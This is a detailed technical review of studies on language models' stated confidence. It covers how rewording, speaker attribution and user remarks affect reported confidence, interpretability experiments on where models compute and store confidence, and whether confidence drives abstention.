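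$$\text{P-RB} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Std}_m\,(c_{im})$$

where $c_{im}$ is the confidence for question $i$ under wording $m$. The standard deviation covers only the wordings that gave an answer with the same meaning as the default one, which were 64% to 88% of them, depending on the dataset. The score therefore ignores every case in which a new wording changed the answer. Since the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, P-RB runs from 0.5 to 1, not from 0 to 1.

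Stated confidence scored 0.986 when the request for an answer changed, and 0.913 in a second experiment, in which Xia and colleagues changed only the request for confidence. The average standard deviation was thus about six times as large in the second experiment (0.087 instead of 0.014).

This comparison is somewhat uneven. As Xia and colleagues point out, if a new instruction leaves the answer the same, the later request for confidence is almost the same text as before, so the model's confidence has little reason to change. The changes to the confidence request were also larger. Five of the seven versions asked for a number, and the other two asked for a phrase, which the researchers converted to a number. The highest phrase, "Almost Certain", counted as 0.95. A model that was completely certain every time would therefore get 1 five times and 0.95 twice, for a P-RB of 0.977. The conversion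 could explain some of the difference, though probably not most of it.

The averages also hide large changes in confidence on individual questions. One of the Mistral models gave the same answer to a question about the element with the symbol Ti under all ten instructions, but its stated confidence was 1 under five of them and 0 under the other five. If confidence varied this much on 2.8% of questions and stayed constant on the rest, P-RB would still be 0.986. Ordinary rewordings also don't show the worst case. Research from July 2025 found that small perturbations can lower stated confidence when they are chosen to do so.

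Example scores in a prompt can also affect the confidence scores a model gives. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, varied the scores in worked examples given to base models (models without instruction tuning). When two examples had the same score, the models' own scores clustered together, and a very high example score pushed them towards 8–10 out of 10.

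*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) uses a cleaner design on newer models, keeping the answers of Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash to 99 trivia questions fixed and asking for confidence again with two equivalent prompts. If a model samples its score, such a study also needs to repeat requests in identical words. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that Claude's repeated self-ratings of the same question had an average standard deviation of 0.021 on one benchmark and 0.127 on another. The second figure is larger than the 0.087 from rewording, although Xia and colleagues avoided sampling in their robustness tests.

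### Robustness or indifference

A model that always reports 90% confidence passes every rewording test, but confidence is only useful if it also falls when the answer becomes less likely to be right.

Calibration error and AUROC don't necessarily expose this problem. Xia and colleagues simulated questions whose chance of a correct answer was spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their estimator reported that chance as its confidence, whatever the answer was. It had almost no calibration error, and its AUROC was 0.83. One can derive this figure. Among correct answers, confidence $c$ has density $2c$, and the share of wrong answers with confidence below $c$ is $2c - c^2$, so

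$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 2c\,(2c - c^2)\,dc = \frac{4}{3} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{6}$$

The estimator ranks answers well because it separates easy questions from hard ones, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

To test for this in real models, Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Their sensitivity score is the absolute difference between the average gap in confidence between answers from the largest and smallest groups and the average gap within the largest group. Stated confidence scored only 0.03 to 0.08 on the four datasets. P(True), the probability the model gives the token "True" when asked whether an answer is true, scored 0.18 to 0.28.

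Part of the low score could come from questions on which all ten answers agreed, because the largest and smallest groups are then the same and the formula gives zero. A separate comparison avoids this by looking at questions where one group was right and the other wrong. Stated confidence scored 0.089 on these questions, compared with 0.084 where both groups were right or both were wrong, so it responded very little to whether the answer was correct. P(True) scored 0.347, compared with 0.231. Because the formula ignores the sign, even this higher score doesn't show that the right answers got the higher confidence.

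Kim and Kang supplied the answers for models to rate and found a similar weakness. Models gave the standard form of the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. On questions they had got wrong, they gave their own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one, and 0.044 more than another model's wrong answer. Stated confidence also changed with how a correct answer was written, which should have made no difference.

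Newer models can have the same problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a task about authors' ages. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88.0 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 5.2, which, according to the paper, suggests that the scores contain almost no information about individual items. The correlation between stated confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, whose stated confidence tended to be higher when they were wrong. This is only one unusual task, and the correlations may be higher on ordinary questions.

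### Asking before the model answers

If stated confidence depends so little on the answer, a researcher can ask for it without asking for an answer. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) call this *answer-free confidence estimation*. They showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, then asked for the answers in a separate prompt. The questions came from high school, college and expert-level science.

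The table gives average calibration error in percentage points, calculated from the figures for each subject and level. (The published averages for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o appear to have been swapped, so the reported 58.4% reduction for GPT-4o should be about 43%.)

| Model | Answer and confidence together | Ten answers, then a count | Count without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
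| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The last two columns are the fairest to compare, since in both the models were asked for a count on sets of ten questions. Calibration error was lower without the answers for all three models.

However, much of the improvement seems to come from a general fall in confidence. On college biology, where Llama answered 90% of the questions correctly, answer-free estimation raised its calibration error from 1.4 to 17.1 points. A single count also doesn't show which of the ten answers are likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's estimates followed the difficulty of the questions more closely with this method, but the other two models' estimates still varied little with difficulty.

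In contrast to earlier results, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence stated after answering was usually better calibrated, and a better predictor of correctness, than confidence stated before. The comparison used 1,800 samples in each domain. The improvements were mostly modest and were largest in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal a difficulty that wasn't obvious from the question.

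*CALIBER* (2026) treats the two kinds of confidence as different quantities:

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{prompt}) \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{prompt, reasoning, answer})$$

Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of attempts. Before an attempt, its confidence that it will succeed should be 0.6. After an attempt in which every step checks out, 0.95 might be right. The model has less information before the attempt, so a drop from 0.95 to 0.6 when a researcher asks earlier is not evidence that the wording of the request distorted its confidence.

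### The same answer from the model or the user

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, kept the answer fixed and changed the speaker. They placed each of the four options from MMLU multiple-choice questions either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had chosen it, or in the user's turn, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. The table shows how much confidence and calibration error, each on a scale from 0 to 1, increased when the option was in the assistant's turn rather than the user's.

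| Measure | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.158 | +0.098 | +0.076 | +0.077 |
| Stated percentage | +0.181 | +0.179 | +0.112 | +0.087 |
| Stated phrase | +0.268 | +0.261 | +0.222 | +0.113 |

The increase varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 0.354 in Qwen3 30B but only 0.015 in Llama 3.1 70B. The average increase was also positive on school mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and a version of MMLU without options.

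Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this *ownership bias*. Their two conditions contain the same answers, so agreement with the answers can't explain the difference. It could if they had compared a model's own answers with other people's, since a model may agree more with answers it would have chosen.

But the wording changed along with the speaker. For stated confidence, the prompt asked about "your answer" when the answer was in the assistant's turn and "the answer" when it was in the user's. The opening instruction also changed. Asking about "the answer" in both conditions would show how much the turn contributes by itself. A researcher could also keep the turn the same and change only the answer's label, for example by replacing "Your previous answer" in the prompt from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) with "A student's answer".

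Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that the result contrasts with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, because a sycophantic model would have more confidence in the user's answer. But the user in these prompts only presents an answer and asks about it, without claiming to believe it. A model that strongly tends to agree with users' opinions could therefore still show the effect in the table.

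They recommend putting a model's answer in the user's turn to get better-calibrated confidence. This reduces calibration error, but any general fall in confidence would do the same. Exactly one option in four is correct, so confidence should average 0.25 across the options. Depending on the measure, it averaged between 0.50 and 0.79 in the assistant's turn and between 0.34 and 0.61 in the user's turn. For the open models' stated confidence, the fall in ECE almost exactly equals the fall in confidence. AUROC would show whether the change also helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

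One of the largest improvements looks doubtful. For phrases in the user's turn, Qwen3 4B had a Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, counted as 1 or 0) of 0.060. The model chose the right option for 73% of questions, and a forecaster that can't choose more accurately than that should expect a Brier score of at least (1 − 0.73)/4, or about 0.068. Either the model judged answers better than it chose them, or luck or an error lowered the score.

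The speaker can also be a character that the model plays. Xu and colleagues asked models to answer as an expert or a layman, and the models reported more confidence as experts even though their accuracy was similar. Confidence also varied with the character's race, gender and age, and was lower for female characters than for others. These prompts did not change how well the models answered, so the differences in confidence had no basis in performance.

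### Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a user's attitude affects a model's confidence. They put a short remark before the task: praise such as "Your last answer was perfect", criticism, or an irrelevant sentence about discussing philosophy with a toaster. They used eight classification tasks and three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also tried instructing the models to make their stated confidence match their internal probabilities.

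| Added text | Mean stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Instruction to match probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probability. The instruction to match probabilities did not significantly change either.

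The irrelevant remarks are the most useful control here. They expressed no attitude but still raised confidence by 0.23, more than half the effect of approval. Criticism raised confidence slightly less than the irrelevant remarks did. So the experiment shows that extra text before a task can raise stated confidence, but it is only weak evidence that the attitude matters. With three remarks of each kind, the remaining difference between approval and irrelevant remarks could come from the particular sentences.

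The higher scores may partly explain the lower correlations. Stated confidence was already above 8 out of 10, so a further rise can cluster more of the scores near the top, leaving too little variation to track anything. Across their 30 models, Zhang and colleagues found that a narrower spread of stated confidence went with a weaker correlation. Even without added remarks, the average correlation within a setting was only 0.135.

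The model gave its answer and its confidence score in the same response, so a remark might have changed the score by changing the answer, or it might have changed only the score. Repeating the experiment with fixed answers would rule out the first possibility. Even then, a remark could affect the model's assessment of the answer or only how the model turns that assessment into a score, and telling these apart requires interventions on the model's activations.

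## Interventions inside the model on stated confidence

To separate a model's assessment of its answer from the score it reports, researchers must first find out whether the model assesses its answer before being asked to. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for such an assessment, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers.

The study compares two hypotheses about when a model assesses its confidence in an answer. In the first, the model works out its confidence only when it reaches the request to state it. In the second, the model assesses the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result, and retrieves it if asked.

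### Computed on request or stored after the answer

Gemma first answered trivia questions and got 77.4% right. A second prompt repeated the question and Gemma's answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose one of ten confidence phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:". Each phrase began with a different token, so the first token Gemma generated identified the phrase. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

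The two most important tokens are the newline right after the answer and the final colon. The activation at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the newline's activation can't contain anything computed in response to the request for confidence, which comes later. If Gemma stores an assessment of its answer at the newline, changing that activation should predictably raise or lower the reported confidence.

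Kumaran and colleagues' claim that Gemma makes this assessment while answering is less certain, because their experiments examine what Gemma computes when it reads its answer back. They note that reading an answer produces the same activations as generating it, but that holds only if the preceding text is the same. Gemma had generated its answers after a different prompt, and the second prompt began by referring to "an answer you previously provided", which suggests that a judgment may follow.

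### Where interventions change the score

The first experiment used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed direction to an activation:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the average activation from 25 trials rated "Almost certain" minus the average from 25 rated "No chance", scaled to 3% of the usual size of activations at that layer. The strength $\alpha$ was 2 or 5. Subtracting $v$ instead of adding it should lower confidence. Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, so $v$ can't simply represent whether an answer is correct.

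The second experiment replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, then restored one clean activation at a time, much as in causal tracing. The third left the answer unchanged and replaced one activation with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials (*mean ablation*). The table shows where each had its largest effect.

| Intervention | At the newline | At the final colon |
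|---|---|---|
| Steering | Layers 21–25 | Layers 30–35 |
| Restoring after corruption | Layer 25, about 24% of confidence recovered | After layer 30, almost full recovery |
| Mean ablation | Layer 25, partial disruption | After layer 30, partial disruption |

None of these had an effect at the token right after the newline. The earlier peak at the newline fits the second hypothesis, since the model would have to store an assessment before retrieving it at the colon. The almost full recovery at the colon means little, as does recovery at the prompt's last token in causal tracing.

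The corruption experiment also has a weakness. It used only high-confidence trials, and after the corruption Gemma output the lowest phrase, "No chance", which is a reasonable rating for an unreadable answer. Restoring the newline may therefore have given the later layers information that a readable answer was present, but no information about how good it was.

Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether steering pushed activations outside their natural range. At the newline, activations from two different questions usually had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Steered activations stayed in that range at the lower strength but fell to 0.992–0.994 at the higher one, although the paper describes all the interventions as staying within it. General damage still seems unlikely to explain the results, because steering shifted the next token's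 activation by about as much without changing the score.

### Same-confidence swaps

The three experiments don't rule out that the newline stores the answer's content and that Gemma judges it later. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues copied the newline's activation from one trial (the donor) into another (the recipient), leaving the recipient's question and answer unchanged.

The decisive test of whether a swap transfers confidence is to compare it with a swap from a donor that has a different question but the same level of confidence as the recipient. Swapping from a low-confidence donor into a high-confidence recipient isn't enough, because an activation from an unrelated question might just confuse the model. Confusion would tend to lower high scores and raise low ones, since they have little room to move the other way, and a transfer of confidence would produce the same pattern. These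 invented numbers show how the comparison works.

| Recipient | No swap | High-confidence donor | Low-confidence donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Low confidence | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The low-confidence donor lowers the first recipient's confidence by 0.28, but the high-confidence donor also lowers it by 0.06. Only the remaining 0.22 can be due to the donor's confidence.

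In the real experiment, swaps between confidence levels moved scores towards the donor's level more than same-confidence swaps did. The effect peaked at layer 26 for the newline, appeared later for the colon, and was absent at the token after the newline. Each condition had 400 recipients, but the low-confidence ones came from a pool of only 221 trials, so many appeared more than once.

The swaps can't quite establish Kumaran and colleagues' conclusion that the newline does more than encode content that correlates with confidence. Donors and recipients had questions and answers of similar length, but the researchers did not match them on topic. If Gemma usually gives high confidence scores for capital cities and low ones for minor painters, the newline could store "capital city", and a later layer could turn that into a high score. Swaps between high-confidence trials would then have little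 effect, and swaps between confidence levels would shift the score, as observed. Using the same question for the donor and the recipient, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, would remove the difference in topic.

### Blocking attention

Kumaran and colleagues set attention from chosen tokens to chosen earlier ones to zero, to trace how information gets from the answer to the confidence score. The table gives the share of trials in which the first token of the confidence phrase changed.

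| Blocked route | First token changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon to the token after the newline (control) | About 10% |
| Final colon to the question and answer | About 10% |
| All later tokens to the newline | 20% |
| All later tokens to the last answer token | 50% |
| The same, except that the newline can still read it | 20% |
| All later tokens to the whole answer | 70% |
| The same, except that the newline can still read it | 40% |

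The second row rules out the simplest form of computation on request, in which the final colon attends directly to the question and answer. But more than a hundred tokens lie between the newline and the colon, and many of them belong to the request. If the model computed a confidence level at those tokens by attending to the answer, that would still be computation on request. The last row suggests that something like this happens. When only the newline could attend to the answer, 40% of first tokens still changed, so other tokens normally get information from the answer too.

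Blocking only the route from colon to newline had no effect with this prompt, presumably because the information could go through the tokens in between. With a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking that route changed about 21% of scores, with a peak at layers 30–36. Blocking the newline from the answer changed about 20%, with a peak at layers 22–28. The control again changed about 10%. The order of the peaks fits a path from the answer through the newline to the colon. Kumaran and colleagues call stored assessment the dominant mechanism but not the only one. "Dominant" seems strong when cutting off the newline leaves roughly 80% of first tokens unchanged, though backup routes could be hiding some of the newline's importance.

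The newline also had a specific role with a 0–100 scale, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering, restoring or swapping the newline's activation worked, but mean ablation had no effect. The researchers attribute the lack of effect to copies of the information in the reasoning text, especially near its end.

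### What token probabilities leave unexplained

The stored value could simply be a record of how probable the answer's tokens were. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues fitted linear models that predicted stated confidence from six summaries of those probabilities, such as their mean and minimum, and then added the newline's activation. The activation's unique contribution is

$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{probabilities}}$$

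where $R^2$ is the share of variance that a model predicts on held-out data. The six summaries explained 0.10, and the activation added 0.38 at layer 40, for a total of 0.48. Another analysis in the same paper gives an $R^2$ of about 0.75 for the newline's activation alone. The two analyses probably differ because they set the regression penalty differently. By either figure, stated confidence was more than a linear readout of the answer's token probabilities.

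Kumaran and colleagues interpret the rest as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. If so, that evaluation didn't make stated confidence more accurate than the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens, which separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. An activation also contains information about the topic and the type of answer, and either could predict a confidence score without the model evaluating the answer.

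There is better evidence that stated confidence doesn't come from the process that produced the answer. The model generates the answer's first token from the colon just before it, but steering, restoring or ablating that colon did not change stated confidence.

### Replacing a wrong answer with the true one

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compared two answers to the same question, which the Gemma swaps did not do. They tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA and NQOpen, which require free-text answers, and on MMLU, which is multiple-choice. Each model answered a question and then, in a second turn, rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the true one, left the rest of the conversation unchanged and ran the second turn again, a method they call *truth injection*.

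Confidence on a 100-point scale has no single pair of outputs to compare, so they averaged over two sets of scores:

$$D = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in H} z_c - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in L} z_c$$

The set $H$ contains the high scores 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, and $L$ contains the low scores 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The logit of the first token of score $c$ is $z_c$. If the high scores have an average logit of 12 and the low ones an average of 4, $D$ is 8. Subtracting the low-score average guards against interventions that merely lower every logit. On PopQA, the change in $D$ after truth injection correlated with the change in the reported score at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

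The next step was to find which parts of the model produced a high $D$. Zhao and colleagues treated each model as a network of attention heads and feed-forward layers. Qwen has 527,743 possible connections between them and Llama has 693,267, too many to patch one at a time. They estimated the effect of each connection with *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG):

$$\text{score} = (a_{\text{wrong}} - a_{\text{true}}) \times \text{average gradient of } D$$

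where $a_{\text{wrong}}$ and $a_{\text{true}}$ are the values sent along the connection with the wrong and the true answer. The average covers five points on the way from one value to the other. A single gradient can miss an effect completely. Suppose the output rises with $a$ up to 1 and then stays flat, and $a$ goes from 0 to 2. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. With five points starting at 0 (0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6), three gradients are 1 and two are 0, so the estimate is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. With points from 0.4 to 2, it is 0.8. The paper prints both versions of the formula, and in this example neither is exact.

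The estimates therefore need to be checked with real interventions. Removing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of $D$ on PopQA and NQOpen. Keeping only those connections preserved at least 70% of the difference between the two prompts. Removing 3,000 random connections would show how much of the drop in $D$ comes from removing that many connections, regardless of which ones.

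Zhao and colleagues also added up the scores for each component and tested the top ten. In Qwen, these were mostly feed-forward layers from 24 to 35, the last third of the model. In Llama, two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 and several later feed-forward layers had the largest effects. Replacing Qwen's top ten together, at the last token, with their activations from the true-answer run lowered $D$ by 8.5 on PopQA, while their separate effects added up to about 20.3. One reason may be that earlier components act through later ones, so the sum counts the same influence more than once.

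Several early feed-forward layers in Llama had high attribution scores but no effect in this test. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these layers only relay information. But the test replaced activations only at the last token, where the first few layers contain very little information about the answer. The original and replacement activations there are nearly identical, so swapping them has no effect, even if those layers do something important at the answer's own tokens.

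### How stable the list of components is

An attribution score averaged over many questions doesn't show how much the top-ten list of components would change with a different sample. The available checks compare whole lists. Eight components were in the top ten on all three datasets for Qwen, and seven for Llama. Changing which scores counted as high or low kept at least nine of the ten for Qwen on PopQA. Three rewordings of the confidence request kept eight, seven and six of the ten, and the average fall in $D$ ranged from 3.35 to 10.63 across wordings.

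Overlap between two top-ten lists means less when few components could have reached the top ten. If late feed-forward layers tend to score highly for any output, and only the 12 from layer 24 to layer 35 could have reached the top ten, two lists of ten drawn at random from those 12 would share 8.3 components on average. It would be more informative to resample the questions many times and count how often each component reaches the top ten. This would also show whether the components just inside the top ten differ reliably from those just outside.

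### Cases chosen by their response

Zhao and colleagues ran the attribution only on wrong answers for which truth injection sharply lowered $D$. They excluded cases in which the true answer raised confidence or changed it little, because opposite effects would cancel out in the average. This selection is sensible for finding a mechanism, but it means that in every selected case the model had less confidence in the truth than in its own mistake.

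They then replaced the wrong answer with answers other than the correct one, using Qwen on PopQA. In their example, the model had answered that Henry Feilden was an architect.

| Replacement | Example | Average change in $D$ | Top ten shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Same meaning, other words | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Wrong but plausible | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
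| Unrelated, similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

In these controls, a wrong occupation lowered confidence almost as much as the right one did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct. Without the controls, the components would look like detectors of truth or error.

To check whether the selection alone could have produced this table, suppose the original answer and its replacements all had values of $D$ drawn at random from the same distribution. Selecting large falls would then pick questions where the original answer's value happened to be high and the true answer's happened to be low, to about the same degree. Another replacement would have an average value, so its fall would be about half as large. In the table, the falls for the plausible wrong answer and the unrelated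 one were 91% and 102% as large as the fall for the true answer. The large falls therefore came from unusually high confidence in the original answer, not from unusually low values for the true answer.

The selection does weaken the claim about correctness. A researcher who removes every case in which the truth raises confidence can't use the remaining cases to show that confidence is insensitive to the truth. Zhao and colleagues also ran the attribution on the cases in which confidence rose, and none of the top ten components were in the first top ten. They conclude that the first circuit is specific to overconfidence, but the difference might come from the ranking. If they ranked components by signed scores, a late layer that carried the change in both groups would be at the top of one list and the bottom of the other. Ranking by absolute size would settle this.

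Steering the ten components improved calibration, but that is weak evidence about what they do. Both models were badly overconfident, with only about 20% of their NQOpen answers correct, so almost anything that lowered their confidence scores would have helped. On PopQA, mean ablation reduced Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. A model right 20% of the time that always reported 20% confidence would do about as well, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. Moderate steering had a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146), which suggests it preserved more of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Platt scaling, which adjusts the reported scores without changing the model, reduced the ECE to 0.008.

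### Fit with the question and insensitivity to correctness

One study reports that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, while the other reports a circuit that is largely insensitive to correctness. The two studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Gemma study | Study of the 3B models |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | 27 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
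| Cases | High and low confidence | Wrong answers in which confidence fell after truth injection |
| What the researchers changed | Activations | The answer, then activations |
| Main location | The newline after the answer | The last token before the score |
| Measure | The chosen phrase and its logit compared with the other nine | High scores compared with low scores |

The findings may not conflict. If a model wrongly represents Feilden as an architect, "architect" should score higher than "politician" when the model evaluates how well each answer fits the question. An evaluation based on such representations would favor the model's mistakes and look insensitive to correctness in any sample made up of mistakes. The Gemma experiments don't contradict this, because none of their interventions compared a right answer with a wrong one.

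"Board game" is harder to explain this way. It is absurd as an occupation, so a model that evaluates fit should have much less confidence in it than in "priest", yet $D$ fell only 0.97 further than for "priest". $D$ seems to have had room to fall more. It averaged about 10 before replacement, so a fall of 8.68 would leave it slightly above zero, which would mean no clear preference between high and low scores. Perhaps a 3-billion-parameter model only detects that the answer isn't the one it would have given, and Gemma can do more. Kim and Kang's finding that models distinguish poorly between right and wrong answers to the same question suggests that size isn't the whole explanation.

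A direct test would be to run truth injection on Gemma with all its wrong answers, then swap the newline's activation between the two versions of each question. If the newline stores an evaluation of fit, the swap should transfer the difference in confidence between "priest" and "board game". If it stores only a topic or a general level of confidence, the swap should change very little.

### From confidence to abstention

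A stored assessment would matter more if the model used it for something besides answering questions about its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether models use confidence to decide when not to answer. The study has four phases and uses 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

1. The model answers every question. The researchers record the probability of the chosen option, recalibrated on other questions, and ask separately for stated confidence.
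2. The model can abstain by choosing a fifth option.
3. The researchers steer the model's activations while it chooses.
4. The prompt tells the model to abstain if its confidence is below a threshold, which varies from 0 to 100% in steps of 10.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions. It answered 69.1% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 63.7% of all questions. Confidence from the first phase was a better predictor of whether the model would abstain than the question's difficulty or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. Stated confidence also improved the predictions in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for token-probability confidence.

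Steering was possible only in Gemma 3 27B. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the abstention rate fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This causal effect is large, but the direction may not represent confidence. The researchers built it by contrasting second-phase trials that had large and small gaps between the probabilities of the best option and the abstention option. A direction that meant only "choose option 5", the abstention option, would also have fitted that contrast. A direction built from first-phase trials, which had no abstention option, would be a cleaner test.

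A mediation analysis attributes 67.1% of the steering effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to answering, and 26.2% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a choice. The mediator is almost the same thing as the outcome, though. Let $C_5$ be the probability of abstaining, $C_i$ the probability of answer $i$, $m_0$ the gap between the best answer and abstention before steering, and $M$ the mediator, which is the change in that gap. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so

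$$\text{abstain} \iff C_5 > \max_i C_i \iff m_0 + M < 0$$

Once $m_0$ and $M$ are known, nothing else can affect the choice. Yet the analysis finds a direct effect equal to 39% of the total, so the three shares add up to more than 130%. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the nonlinear regression. Imai and colleagues objected to multiplying regression coefficients because of this kind of problem. The fall from 66.5% to 7.0% is better evidence than the division of that fall into shares.

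The fourth phase had 11,000 trials for GPT-4o, one for each question at each of eleven thresholds. The threshold alone predicted abstention with a pseudo-$R^2$ (a rough counterpart of explained variance for yes-or-no outcomes) of 0.11. Adding confidence from the first phase raised it to 0.24, while adding numerical summaries of the question's meaning raised it very little. Those summaries kept only 23% of the variation in the original question embeddings, so they only weakly test how much the question alone could predict.

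GPT-4o didn't follow the thresholds literally. According to the fitted model, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was

$$T_{50} = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6$$

and with 80% confidence this gives about 46%, when a model that followed the instruction would switch at 80%. Gemma almost never abstained with the original wording, even at fairly high thresholds. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. This is another selection by response. It was a practical way to get behavior worth studying, but the result describes Gemma under one favorable wording.

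### "Might", "I don't know" and a number

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared three ways of expressing uncertainty in one small model, Qwen3-4B, using 450 short reasoning problems. In one problem, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If it isn't in the red or the white box, it must be in the blue one. If we know only that it isn't in the white box, it might be in the blue one. The two versions differ by a single premise, so this is a paired edit of content.

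The model almost always expressed certainty when it should have. When the answer was uncertain, it wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when completing a sentence with words like "is" or "might", in 27% when it could say "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, where only a 5 counted as certain.

To see whether the three formats share a mechanism, Mazzaccara and colleagues used *transcoders*, which approximate a feed-forward layer with a large set of features, few of them active at a time. They found 20 features that were more active in the uncertain problems and pushed the output towards "might" or "could". Suppressing these features in uncertain problems the model had handled correctly reduced the share of uncertain wording from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the corresponding certainty features or random features left certain answers unchanged. They conclude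 that certainty is the default and that a small set of features overrides it.

They then amplified the 20 features in cases where the model had been overconfident.

| Format | Overconfident cases | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

Mazzaccara and colleagues explain the last row by saturation, because the score of 5 already had an average probability of 0.95. That explanation doesn't seem sufficient. In the first format, amplification raised the probability of uncertain wording from 0.11 to 0.95, a change of about 5 in log-odds, and an equal change in the other direction would reduce a probability of 0.95 to 0.11. These features more likely have little influence on the number. The researchers had selected them partly for their effect on "might" and "could", so the weaker transfer to other formats isn't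 surprising. The 30 corrected abstentions are therefore better evidence that the features represent more than particular words. If larger models behave the same way, an intervention could make a model hedge in words without changing its numerical confidence.

Uncertainty can also come from a question with more than one meaning. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) took pairs of ambiguous sentences and clearer rewrites, and used the average difference in activations between the two as a steering direction. They then asked models whether a sentence was ambiguous and measured how much steering changed the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". A useful direction should change this measure more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones, so their selectivity score is the difference between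 the two effects. For example, if steering changes the measure by 1.4 on ambiguous sentences and 1.0 on clear ones, selectivity is 0.4.

Steering affected ambiguous sentences more, mainly in the lower-middle layers, but Nikas and colleagues describe the effect as weak. They chose the layer by averaging over eleven strengths, four of which added a vector at least half as large as the activation. The strengths used on Gemma's stated confidence were 6% and 15%, so part of this average comes from activations well outside the normal range. Steering can also create unwarranted doubt. In one of their examples, a steered model was asked when the current Dalai Lama was born and called the question slightly ambiguous because different people have held the title, although "current" identifies the person.

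Steering improved calibration only sporadically, so Nikas and colleagues also fine-tuned models with a penalty on changes outside the ambiguity directions. They report better calibration than with ordinary fine-tuning or with the same number of random directions, and little change in accuracy. The comparison with random directions suggests that the choice of directions matters, not just the restriction on training. Their main evaluations use token-probability confidence, which was better calibrated than stated confidence in preliminary tests.

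## Predicting correct answers from the question alone

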